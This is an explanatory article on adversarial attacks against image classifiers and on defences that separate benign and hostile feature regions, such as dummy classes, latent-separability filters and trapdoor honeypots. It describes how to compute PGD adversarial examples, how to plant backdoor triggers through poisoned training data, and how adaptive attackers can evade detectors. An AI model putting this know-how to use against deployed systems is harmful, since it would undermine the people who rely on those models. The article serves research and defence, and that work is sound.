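# Adaptive attacks on defences that separate feature regions in machine learning models

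## Adversarial examples, poisoned training data and learned features

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "stop sign". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. An attacker can make such a network err by altering a picture it is asked to classify after training, often too slightly for a person to notice, or by tampering with the training examples so that the trained network has a hidden flaw.

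Researchers have responded with many defences, many of which other researchers later broke. Some of these defences separate ordinary and hostile inputs into different regions of the network's feature space. An attacker who knows this can try to make hostile inputs that fall in the ordinary region. To judge whether such an attack works, readers need some knowledge of how attackers compute their attacks and what the percentages in the literature measure.

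### From pixels to class scores

A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, giving 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255 (or between 0 and 1 after rescaling). The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by learned weights, adds learned offsets and applies a simple non-linear function. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations.

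*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) divides the network into two parts. The first, the feature extractor, turns the picture into a feature representation, which is the vector of activations in some late layer. The second, often just a set of weighted sums, turns that vector into one score per class, called a logit. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so logits of 4, 2 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

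A network's features emerge from training, and nobody assigns them meanings. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the images that most strongly excite a single late-layer unit and those that most strongly excite a random combination of units. The images within each set shared recognisable traits, to about the same degree in both sets. The researchers concluded that the space of activations as a whole, more than any individual unit, holds the information about what a picture shows. This is one reason to think in terms of regions of that space.

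Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights shows which way to adjust each weight. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and differentiate the loss with respect to the input. This gives 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value in the picture, each measuring the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, computes these numbers with little computation, but it requires white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters.

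### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

Szegedy and colleagues used input gradients to find tiny changes that flipped a network's prediction, and named the altered pictures adversarial examples. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the definition that is now usual. Suppose a network correctly classifies a picture x as class c. Another picture x′ is an adversarial example if the network's highest logit on x′ belongs to a class other than c, x′ is a valid image, and the distance between x and x′ is at most a stated limit ε. The most common distance, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single colour value. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, which allows all 3,072 colour values in a picture to change at once, each by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale.

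Random noise of the same size as an adversarial change has very little effect. In Szegedy and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, 51% were still classified correctly under noise heavy enough to make them hardly readable, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large left none correctly classified. The direction of a change matters far more than its size, and attackers can use the gradient to find that direction.

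The standard way to exploit it is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

where L is the loss, θ the fixed weights, y the correct label and α the step size. The attacker moves every colour value by α in whichever direction raises the loss. The operation Π then pulls back any value that has strayed beyond the perturbation limit or outside the range of a valid image.

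This example follows three colour values through one step partway into an attack, using the same settings as Mądry and colleagues, a limit of 8 and a step size of 2 on the 0–255 scale.

| Original value | Current value | Gradient | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 127 | +0.004 | 129 | 128 |
| 200 | 195 | −0.9 | 193 | 193 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.02 | −1 | 0 |

Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so the first value moves as far as the second, although its gradient is hundreds of times smaller. It would exceed the limit of 120 + 8, so the attacker sets it to 128. The third would fall below the range of valid colours, so the attacker sets it to 0. The attacker then recomputes the gradient at the new picture and takes another step, commonly for 7 to 100 rounds. The first round starts from a random point within the limit.

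*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced the one-step forerunner of PGD, proposes that changes this small matter because networks behave almost linearly over short distances, so many small effects add up. Suppose that on the 0–1 scale the gradient averages 0.05 in magnitude. A single step of 2/255 across 3,072 values then raises the loss by about 3,072 × 0.05 × 0.0078, or 1.2, which cuts the correct class's probability by more than two thirds.

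### AutoAttack and its success condition

PGD can fail even when a model is not robust. When a network gives its answer a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer's limited precision rounds it to zero. The attacker then has no direction to follow, even if there are many adversarial examples nearby. Croce and Hein showed on one CIFAR-10 model that dividing the logits by a constant, which does not change the network's decisions, made the attack effective again.

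Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed bundle of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that chooses its own step sizes, starting large and halving them when progress stalls;
- the same algorithm with an objective that rescaling the logits cannot affect, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary into another class;
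- Square Attack, a random search that sees only the scores and uses no gradients.

A picture counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network still classifies correctly under attack, and it means little unless the attack and the limit are stated. Variety among the attacks matters, since one CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy against the first attack and 0.00% against the second. Across 49 models from published defences, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and more than ten percentage points lower in 13.

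The condition for success is that some other class outscores the true one. In symbols, with z for the logits and y for the true class,

$$z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i < 0$$

AutoAttack counts a misclassification as a success whichever class replaces the correct one. This is right for an ordinary classifier, where every other class is a wrong answer, but it is a poor fit for a network with spare output classes that the defender reads as the original label. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this gap. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, and it is best treated as one.

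### Adversarial training

The defence with the best record does not divide the feature space by design. In adversarial training, the trainer attacks the network throughout training, typically with PGD, and teaches it to give the altered pictures their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues express this as a problem with two layers,

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

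in which the inner maximisation is the attacker's search over allowed perturbations δ and the outer minimisation is ordinary training against whatever that search turns up. The price is accuracy on unaltered pictures. Their network reached 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training, and the latter version kept 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

Those figures have improved a good deal. Among the 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models from 2018 to 2024 that Bunzel (2026) catalogues in *VanillaBench*, the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the 8/255 limit is 75.28%. That model has 93.6% clean accuracy, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended classifier. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) extrapolates from models of different sizes and predicts that robust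 accuracy will plateau near 90%. It estimates that people would level off at about the same point, because some attacks within the limit produce images that no longer fit their original labels. The limit is therefore only a rough substitute for "a person would see the same thing", and it becomes less reliable as robust accuracy nears the plateau.

### Backdoors planted through training data

A backdoor attack begins earlier, with the training data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the simplest cases. The attacker pastes a small red square onto a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and changes their labels to class 0. A network trained on these data learns to recognise ordinary objects such as cats and lorries, but also learns to associate the red square with class 0. The attacker can then add the square, called the trigger, to a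 new image to steer the network's prediction to class 0.

Two figures measure how well a backdoor attack works. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary test pictures, and it has to stay near that of a model without the backdoor or the victim will reject the network. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of pictures containing the trigger that receive the attacker's label. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) reported both for a traffic-sign detector, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Clean accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the baseline without the backdoor, and the network classified 90.3% of the triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell more sharply than the average, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but improved accuracy on warning signs offset much of that drop.

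Gu and colleagues also found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the late stage of the feature extractor) that became active only when the trigger was present. Given this pattern, a defender might reasonably hope to find poisoned images by their features alone. Many defences rely on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean training samples form distinct groups in the feature representation. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that this is an assumption about the attacker's behaviour as much as about networks, and an attacker who knows of it can try to violate it. They also built a backdoor by pasting photorealistic hats onto pictures of cats, leaving every label correct. A filter with no further assumptions cannot distinguish such a trigger from the other features of the data.

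### Measures for detectors

Many defences try to flag hostile inputs instead of classifying them correctly, so evaluating them requires different measures. A detector typically gives each input a suspicion score and flags everything above a threshold. Its detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of hostile inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

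The detection rate is a share of hostile inputs and the false positive rate is a share of clean ones, so when hostile inputs are rare, a filter can remove far more clean inputs than hostile ones. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a 1% poisoning attack alters 500 of them. A filter with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate removes 475 of the poisoned images along with 2,475 clean ones, so more than four fifths of the images it removes are clean. Whether the remaining 25 poisoned images are enough to create a backdoor depends on the trigger and the task, but Khaddaj and colleagues cite effective attacks on web-scale datasets that needed only about 100 poisoned examples.

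To avoid choosing a single threshold, researchers often report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hostile input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly at low false positive rates. For example, one with an AUC of 0.98 might catch nothing until its threshold is loose enough to flag 2% of benign inputs. All three measures hold only for the attack that produced the hostile inputs, so they don't show how well the detector would handle an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence.

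### Why the time of the attack matters

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks on predictive models by the stage at which they happen. Evasion attacks, which use adversarial examples, happen after deployment, while poisoning happens during training. Backdoor attacks involve both stages, because the attacker must plant a trigger in the training data and later present it at test time. A defender can therefore look for a backdoor both in the training set and in the inputs the model receives at test time.

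The stage of the attack also affects what an attacker can do with the benign region, the part of the feature space that ordinary inputs occupy. At test time the network's mapping from pictures to features is fixed, so the attacker looks for a small change to the picture that moves its representation to where ordinary pictures of some wrong class lie. With white-box access, the attacker can use gradients to find this change and check the result before submitting the picture.

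Someone who poisons training data acts before the network has learned its features. The poisoned samples must teach the network to respond to the trigger, yet still blend in with clean samples of the target class when the defender inspects the trained network's features. The attacker usually has to plan for this on a substitute model and hope that the victim's network arranges its features similarly. But the poisoned samples also help shape those features, so the attacker has some influence over where the benign region ends up.

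## Separated feature regions and attacks confined to the benign one

How easily an attacker can avoid the region a defender has set aside for hostile inputs depends on how the defender separated the regions and whether that separation affects where attacks land.

### What counts as separation

Let h(x) be whatever the defender monitors when the network processes an input x. It could be the feature representation, the list of class scores or the output of an added module. A defence separates feature regions if

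- the defender has marked out two non-overlapping sets of values of h, a benign region B and a hostile region H;
- ordinary inputs nearly always fall in B, so that Pr[h(x) ∈ B] ≥ 1 − α for some small α;
- the defender does something different with inputs that fall in H, such as rejecting them, deleting them from the training set or changing their labels.

An altered picture x′ is a benign-only attack if the network mislabels it and h(x′) lies in B. A backdoor attack of this kind also needs the poisoned training samples to lie in B, because the defender inspects them. The defender's choice of B and H does not determine where hostile inputs fall, because the attacker chooses x′.

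Defenders have separated features in three ways. One is component separation, in which a distinct part of the network supplies the evidence of an attack. *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors* (Zhang, Chang and Lee, 2020) attaches a watermark decoder to a classifier and flags any input for which the decoder's output is abnormal. *Learning to Disentangle Robust and Vulnerable Features for Adversarial Detection* (Joe, Hwang and Shin, 2019) uses one autoencoder per class. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from it. Here each autoencoder produces two codes, which have eight numbers each for handwritten digits. The classifier uses the code for "robust" features, and the detector uses the code for "vulnerable" ones.

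In class separation, the defender adds an extra output, a dummy class, for each real class. The hostile region H is the set of score lists in which a dummy class has the highest score.

In cluster separation, ordinary and hostile inputs pass through the same layers, with no extra parts, and the defender relies on their representations forming distinct groups. Filters for poisoned data that assume latent separability work this way, as do trapdoor defences, where the defender recognises a trapped input by a characteristic pattern of activations.

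The silhouette score is a common measure of how separate clusters are. For each sample, it is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the other members of the sample's own group and b is the average distance to the members of the other group. A mean near 1 indicates two tight, distant groups, and a mean near 0 indicates that they overlap. In *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022), six established backdoor attacks all produced scores above 0.25, while two attacks designed to make poisoned samples blend in with clean ones produced much weaker separation. An attacker can therefore reduce this kind of separation without access to the model, by choosing the poisoned samples, whereas removing a component or an output class requires that access.

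### The defender's argument

All three designs rest on the same argument, which has three premises:

1. Existence: there is a region, distinct from the one that ordinary inputs occupy, that hostile inputs can fall in.
2. Entry: attacks on the network end up in that region.
3. Recognition: the defender can tell when an input is in that region, without flagging many ordinary inputs.

If all three conditions hold, the defender catches the attacks. For the last two, the share of successful attacks that enter the hostile region is multiplied by the share of those that the detector recognises. If the detector recognises 99% of inputs in that region and every successful attack enters it, the defender catches 99% of them. If only a fifth enter it, the defender catches about 20%, even though the detector has not changed. Testing the detector on inputs placed in the hostile region by hand will give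 99% in both cases.

The premise that a hostile region exists is usually the easiest to support. Defenders who build the region themselves can check that it is there, but those who hope to find one already in the network need evidence. Joe and colleagues provide some by generating adversarial examples against one classifier and training a new classifier only on those examples, labelled with the first classifier's wrong answers. A picture that looks like a 7 to a person might be labelled 3. The new classifier still reached up to 98% accuracy on ordinary handwritten digits and up to 78% on a five-class set of clothing pictures. Adversarial changes towards a given label must therefore share something that also occurs in genuine pictures with that label. The researchers infer from this that adversarial inputs for each label share a distribution in some latent space, which a detector could learn.

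That inference covers only the attacks Joe and colleagues collected. To extend it to others, they train the detector through a repeated game. The attacker knows the defence and alters pictures to look benign in both codes. The defender then retrains the autoencoders so that those pictures register in the vulnerable code, and the two repeat this until the attack stops working. Joe and colleagues argue that the defender must win eventually, because a network with finitely many parameters has finitely many vulnerable features. This guarantee is weak because it puts no limit on the number of rounds, and when the game does stop, the defender knows only that this particular attack no longer succeeds.

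Their final test is close to a benign-only attack as defined above. The attacker had to make the vulnerable code less probable, and the robust code more probable, than they are for the average ordinary picture of the predicted class. The strongest version succeeded on about 30% of digits and 19% of clothing pictures. The changes were large, at about 47 and 41 per pixel respectively (root mean square, on the 0–255 scale), and many of the altered digits and shoes in the sample pictures had begun to look like the class the network now assigned to them. Joe and colleagues reasonably count that as a failed attack. But their conditions for success are stricter than their detector, which flags a picture only when its vulnerable code is far more probable than usual. Many ordinary pictures would not meet both conditions. The attack therefore probably gets past the detector more often than these rates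 suggest, or with smaller changes.

### A trapdoor that attacks ignore

For defenders who build the hostile region themselves, the weak point is entry. A trapdoor for class t is a perturbation Δ that the defender trains into a model M so that adding it to almost any picture produces the label t:

$$\Pr\big[\arg\max M(x+\Delta) = t\big] \ge 1-\mu$$

for some small μ. This is a statement of existence. The defender hopes that entry follows from it, because an attacker searching for a nearby picture with the label t should come across the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues show that it need not follow, by describing a model that meets the training goal and gives the attacker no reason to go near the trapdoor.

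The model combines three networks. C is an ordinary classifier. W is a trapdoor decoder, which reads off the class of any trapdoor present in the picture. D is a trapdoor detector, whose output is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the picture contains a trapdoor at all. The combined output is a weighted sum:

$$M(x) = D(x)\,W(x) + (1-D(x))\,C(x)$$

D detects the hostile region almost perfectly. Its output is close to 0 on a clean picture, so M gives the same answer as C and is just as accurate. When the picture contains a trapdoor, D is close to 1 and M gives the trapdoor's target label.

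A gradient-based attacker, however, sees only the slope of M. Take the score of any one class. By the product rule, the first part of the sum contributes D∇W + W∇D and the second contributes (1 − D)∇C − C∇D. Together they give

$$\nabla M = D\,\nabla W + (1-D)\,\nabla C + (W-C)\,\nabla D$$

At a clean picture with D = 0.01, this becomes

$$\nabla M = 0.01\,\nabla W + 0.99\,\nabla C + (W-C)\,\nabla D$$

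Leaving aside the last term for now, the gradient of the decoder, the only part that contains information about where the trapdoors lead, is scaled down to a hundredth, while the classifier's gradient is almost unchanged. An attacker who follows ∇M will therefore find roughly the same adversarial examples as if C had no defence, and D will not flag them because they contain no trapdoor. Zhang and colleagues infer this from the fact that an accurate D is small near a clean image.

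The last term complicates the argument because it has no factor of D to shrink it. Suppose that C gives the correct class a score of 0.99 and that W, with no trapdoor to decode, gives it 0.1. Then W − C is −0.89, so the term is −0.89∇D. Because the coefficient is negative, an attacker trying to lower the correct class's score would move in the direction that raises D, which is towards the trapdoor. The argument therefore needs ∇D to be small as well as D, and a function can have a small value at a point where its gradient is large.

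As a rough example, let D = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), the sigmoid of a score s that is linear in the pixel values. Suppose that a trapdoor that changes every colour value by 8/255 takes D from 0.01 to 0.99. The score then has to rise by 9.2, which requires the absolute values of its gradient to sum to about 293. Since ∇D is D(1 − D) times ∇s, the absolute values of ∇D sum to about 2.9 at D = 0.01. Let the corresponding sums be 1.5 for ∇C and 3 for ∇W.

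Tripling s sharpens the detector. D falls from 0.01 to about 0.000001 on a clean picture and rises to about 0.999999 on a trapdoored one. The sizes of the three terms change as follows.

| Term in ∇M | Original detector | Sharpened detector |
|---|---|---|
| D∇W | 0.03 | 0.000003 |
| (1 − D)∇C | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (W − C)∇D | 2.6 | 0.0008 |

The original detector's slope is the largest influence on the attacker and pulls the attack into the trap, even though D is only 0.01. Sharpening the detector removes this pull, so the counterexample works only for a detector that is flat around clean pictures. Training tends to favour such a detector, because sharpening D brings M closer to the desired output on both clean and trapdoored pictures, which lowers the training loss. A defender who improves existence and recognition in this way makes entry less likely.

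Zhang and colleagues also built a model of this type for MNIST handwritten digits. On each of 10,000 test images, they compared the size of the decoder's branch, DW, with that of the classifier's branch, (1 − D)C, and then compared the gradients of the loss through each branch. The classifier's branch dominated in both comparisons, though they plot the distributions without giving summary statistics. They conclude that the trapdoors would contribute nothing to an attack on this model, so the defender would miss it.

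The measurement is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems. The gradient of the classifier's branch is (1 − D)∇C − C∇D, so it includes the detector's gradient, ∇D, scaled by C. For the correct class, C is close to 1, so the branch includes nearly all of ∇D. If the loss gradient follows the gradient of the class score, as the paper assumes elsewhere, the classifier's branch would dominate whether ∇D was small or large. The researchers also measured only at clean images, and D could rise as PGD moves away from them. They report no detection rate for actual attacks on the model.

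The algebra shows that such a model is possible, which is enough for a counterexample, but not how often ordinary training produces one. Trapdoored networks trained in the usual way have caught most standard attacks, so training often does make the trapdoor attract attacks. However, the defender cannot infer this from the model's accuracy on trapdoored pictures and has to test for it separately. Zhang and colleagues instead propose attractors, an attempt to draw attacks out of the benign region by design. They define an attractor by a condition on the attacker's gradient, and their model adds W to C without the weighting, so ∇W keeps its full strength.

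### What the attacker needs

An attacker needs no special knowledge to attack the weighted-sum model, because the standard attack already stays in the benign region. Attacking most defences requires more knowledge, and the knowledge required depends on the kind of separation.

Against clusters, the attacker needs a usable gradient through the features that the defender monitors. The method is to add a second goal to the attack. Besides raising the loss on the correct label, the attacker penalises any x′ whose representation strays from those of ordinary pictures, and follows the gradient of the two goals together. Joe and colleagues did this in their own white-box test, although their detector reads a separate code. Their penalty was

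$$\max\big(0,\; P_v(x') - \overline{P_v}\big)$$

where P_v(x′) is the probability of the altered picture's vulnerable code and the bar denotes the average over ordinary pictures of the predicted class. The penalty is zero once the picture looks no more suspicious than average, so the attacker wastes no effort on looking cleaner than necessary. A weight sets the balance between the two goals, and the researchers searched for a good value by repeatedly narrowing a range. If some step of the defence has no gradient, an attacker can substitute a smooth approximation for it or estimate the slope from many small random changes. Someone who poisons training data has to take these gradients from a substitute model.

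When the components are separate, the attacker needs to be able to extract the classifier. With white-box access to the weighted-sum model, this means deleting D and W and attacking C alone. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own defence, which also joins two networks at the output. Many of their tests assume an attacker who can use the gradients of the joined model but does not know that it has two parts. They say that giving a real attacker this access would make no sense, because the attacker could pull out the original classifier. They also assume that the attacker lacks the original training data, since anyone who had it could train an equivalent classifier. An attacker who can train a good enough copy can therefore extract the classifier, in the broad sense, without access to its parameters.

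Extracting the classifier and attacking it alone is enough only when the resulting attacks do not trigger the detector. Joe and colleagues trained their detector on attacks against the same code that the classifier reads, so extraction alone would not have worked against their defence. The attacker also needed the detector's gradient.

To attack a defence that uses dummy classes, the attacker needs to know which dummy class is paired with which real class. Pushing a picture of a cat into the dummy class for cats achieves nothing, because the defender reads that output as "cat". With white-box access, the attacker can probably work out the pairing quickly by running an ordinary attack on a few pictures of each class and noting which dummy class the model tends to predict.

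### Methods that split activations instead of inputs

Another group of methods is described in similar terms, as separating or disentangling robust from non-robust features, but these methods divide the activations of each input, clean or hostile, into two parts. They reserve no region for hostile inputs and do not flag them, so the three-premise argument does not apply.

*Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023) inserts a module near the end of an adversarially trained network. A small network inside the module scores every activation for robustness and turns the scores into a mask m with values between 0 and 1. Multiplying the activations f by m gives the robust part, and multiplying them by 1 − m gives the non-robust part. The module learns this separation through an auxiliary classifier, which is trained to predict the correct label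 from the robust part and the most likely wrong label from the non-robust part. A second small network is trained to adjust the non-robust part so that it also predicts the correct label. The module then adds the adjusted part to the robust part and passes the sum to the remaining layers.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard mid-sized network, the module raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.11% to 46.41% and lowered clean accuracy from 85.02% to 81.46%. When the researchers ran the network on each part alone, accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.82% with the robust part and 28.39% with the uncorrected non-robust part. The second figure is well above the 10% expected by chance, so the "non-robust" activations still carry a good deal of correct information, unlike a hostile region as defined above.

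The gain also depends on the setting. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, retrained the module as a baseline for their own competing module. In the same setting, they measured a somewhat smaller improvement, 45.92% against 44.28%. With a larger network on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the module did worse than plain adversarial training, at 22.28% against 23.70%.

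None of the attacks in these comparisons was designed with the split in mind. Kim and colleagues made the mask smooth so that gradients would pass through it, and PGD and the gradient-based parts of AutoAttack do exploit those gradients, but only to change the final label. An attacker who knew about the mask could also try to keep the robustness scores high on the activations the attack disrupts, so that the module leaves them uncorrected. This would be the counterpart of a benign-only attack, and the main evaluation includes nothing like it.

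*Mitigating Feature Gap for Adversarial Robustness by Feature Disentanglement* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) separates features only during training. Its method, Adversarial Fine-tuning via Disentanglement, fine-tunes an ordinarily trained network on adversarial examples for 20 passes through the data. Two linear maps turn the last hidden layer into an "intrinsic" vector and a "confused" one. The confused vector is trained to predict the most likely wrong class. The training loss pushes the intrinsic vector away from the confused one in angle and pulls it towards the original network's representation of the clean image. After training, the method discards the map for the confused vector and multiplies the other map into the classifier's final weights, so the network keeps its original size and shape.

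In the same CIFAR-10 setting with ResNet-18, the full method reached 47.40% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 45.48% for plain adversarial fine-tuning. Pulling the representation towards the original network's, without a second vector, reached 46.81%, so disentangling added about 0.6 points.

Zhou and colleagues state that they designed no adaptive attack on the intrinsic vector, because its map becomes part of the classifier. This is reasonable, since no mask, detector or spare class remains at test time for an attacker to avoid, and a white-box attack on the final network targets everything the defender runs. However, it does not rule out a stronger attack on the hidden layer itself, and the paper cites earlier work in which attacks that exploited latent features were highly effective against many defences.

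## Trapdoors that lure attacks to a known region

In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) added weaknesses to a network to create a hostile region, and built a detector around that region. They hoped an attacker's search would run into these weaknesses before it found a natural one. The idea comes from the honeypot in computer security, a decoy machine that looks easy to break into and records whoever tries. Earlier defenders had mostly tried to remove a network's weaknesses or hide the gradients that lead to them.

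### How the defence works

The defender first chooses which labels to protect. This can be a single label, such as an administrator's identity in a face-recognition system, or all of them.

For each protected label t, the defender draws a trapdoor Δ, a small pattern of random colours, and blends it faintly into randomly chosen training pictures. Those pictures then go into the training set a second time with the label t. Inside the pattern, each colour value x becomes

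$$(1-\kappa)\,x + \kappa\,\delta$$

where δ is the pattern's own value and κ is 0.1. A value of 120 under a pattern value of 255 therefore becomes 108 + 25.5, or 133.5. To protect one label, Shan and colleagues used a 6 × 6 square in the bottom right corner. To protect every label, they gave each one five 3 × 3 squares scattered at random, with larger squares for high-resolution pictures of faces.

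The defender then trains the network F on ordinary and trapdoored pictures together:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \ell\big(y, F(x)\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big(t, F(x+\Delta)\big)$$

The first term trains the model to label ordinary pictures correctly, the second trains it to give trapdoored pictures the label t, and λ sets the balance between them. An attacker would plant a backdoor in the same way, but here the model's owner plants it and keeps a record of the trigger.

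After training, the defender runs many trapdoored pictures through the network and averages their feature representations. The average is the trapdoor's signature,

$$S_\Delta = \mathbb{E}_x\big[g(x+\Delta)\big]$$

where g(x) is the vector of activations just before the softmax.

The network predicts a label for each new picture, and the detector compares the picture's representation with the signature for that label. It uses cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The detector flags any picture whose similarity exceeds a threshold. If the defender sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of similarities measured on known clean pictures, the false positive rate is 5%.

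In the example above, the trapdoor changes a colour value by 13.5, more than the usual limit of 8, so an attacker who stays within that limit often can't reproduce the trapdoor exactly. The detector depends on the attack producing features similar to the trapdoor's, even if the pixel changes are different.

### What the theorems prove

Shan and colleagues support the design with two theorems. Both start from a trapdoor that produces the label t with probability at least 1 − μ. Let A(x) be the attacker's altered version of x. Theorem 1 states that if

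$$\cos\big(g(A(x)),\, g(x+\Delta)\big) \ge \sigma$$

for some σ close to 1, then

$$\Pr\big[F(A(x)) = t \neq F(x)\big] \ge 1-\mu$$

An altered picture whose features closely resemble those of a trapdoored picture will get the trapdoor's label about as reliably as the trapdoored picture does.

Theorem 2 covers the case where the defender and the attacker draw their pictures from different distributions. Suppose the total variation distance between these distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event, is at most ρ. The guarantee then falls to 1 − (μ + ρ). If the trapdoor works on 97% of the defender's pictures and ρ is 0.05, an attack with trapdoor-like features succeeds at least 92% of the time. Shan and colleagues take this as a reason to train the trapdoor on a large and varied sample.

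Both theorems derive an attack's success from the similarity of its features to the trapdoor's. The detector needs the converse, that successful attacks have trapdoor-like features, because it would miss any that don't. Shan and colleagues acknowledge this in the body of the paper, where they describe the trapdoor as a sufficient but not necessary condition for a successful attack and say they have not proved that attackers will always follow it. In the abstract, however, they claim to prove that attack inputs will have features very similar to the trapdoor's.

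The proof also assumes part of what is in dispute, namely that once a trapdoor works, the gradient towards it becomes the dominant one at a clean picture. The earlier weighted-sum counterexample shows that a trapdoor can work almost perfectly and barely affect that gradient. Less seriously, the proof treats the two vectors as nearly equal when their cosine similarity is close to 1, although cosine similarity ignores length.

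### Attacks that ignore the trap

Experiments are therefore needed to show whether attacks enter the trap. Shan and colleagues ran six standard attacks, including PGD, its one-step predecessor, and two methods that work around missing or misleading gradients. The table gives the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flagged at a 5% false positive rate when every label had a trapdoor.

| Task | Labels | PGD | Lowest of the six attacks |
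|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 100% | 94.1% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.1% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 100% | 94.0% |
| Faces from YouTube | 1,283 | 100% | 94.8% |

The trapdoors reduced accuracy on clean pictures by at most 1.04 percentage points, even in the face model with its 1,283 trapdoors. When Shan and colleagues made one attack more aggressive by setting it to produce very confident misclassifications, a rival detector's success rate fell from at least 81% to below 2%, while their own detector's stayed between 97% and 100%.

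As a control, they also ran the same attacks against a traffic-sign model with no trapdoor. The resulting pictures were about as similar to the signature as clean pictures were. Against the trapdoored model, the attack pictures and clean pictures differed clearly in their similarity to the signature, showing that training in the trapdoor changed where these attacks ended up.

However, all six attacks aimed for a specific wrong label, which probably helped the defence. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) studied networks with a single backdoor, planted by poisoning 5% or 10% of the training pictures. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor's label was among the least common results of untargeted PGD, and with one type of trigger it came up only 1.03% of the time. An untargeted attack crosses whichever class boundary is nearest, and for most pictures the backdoor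 region was not near.

When Abad and colleagues aimed PGD at the backdoor's label with a limit of 8/255, it succeeded on 97% to 99% of pictures for three types of trigger and 22% for a fourth. Even these successes may not have used the backdoor, because a picture of a cat might become a "dog" by acquiring ordinary dog features instead. These were attackers' backdoors, and nobody ran a trapdoor detector on them, but the training method is close to the one that Shan and colleagues use. A trapdoor for one label should therefore offer little protection against an attacker who will accept any mistake. If every label has a trapdoor, then any wrong answer has one, but the attack may still reach that answer through ordinary features.

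Shan and colleagues also tried several ways of removing the trapdoors. Pruning little-used neurons cut the network's clean accuracy by more than 32 percentage points, and attacks computed on the pruned network succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original. Substitute networks trained on the model's outputs inherited the trapdoors, so the detector still caught more than 95% of the attacks computed on them. An attacker who knew the exact trapdoor could train the network to unlearn it. The detector then caught only 7% of the resulting attacks on traffic signs, but at most 6.7% of those attacks worked on the deployed model. Attacks computed on the network as it was before the defender added the trapdoor worked on the deployed model 3% of the time or less.

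These last results may not be due to the trapdoor. The attacks had to produce one chosen wrong label on a network other than the one they were optimised against, which may be difficult even without a trapdoor. A comparison between two ordinary networks would have separated the two explanations. In any case, an attacker with white-box access can attack the trapdoored model directly, without a substitute.

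### Carlini's first attack

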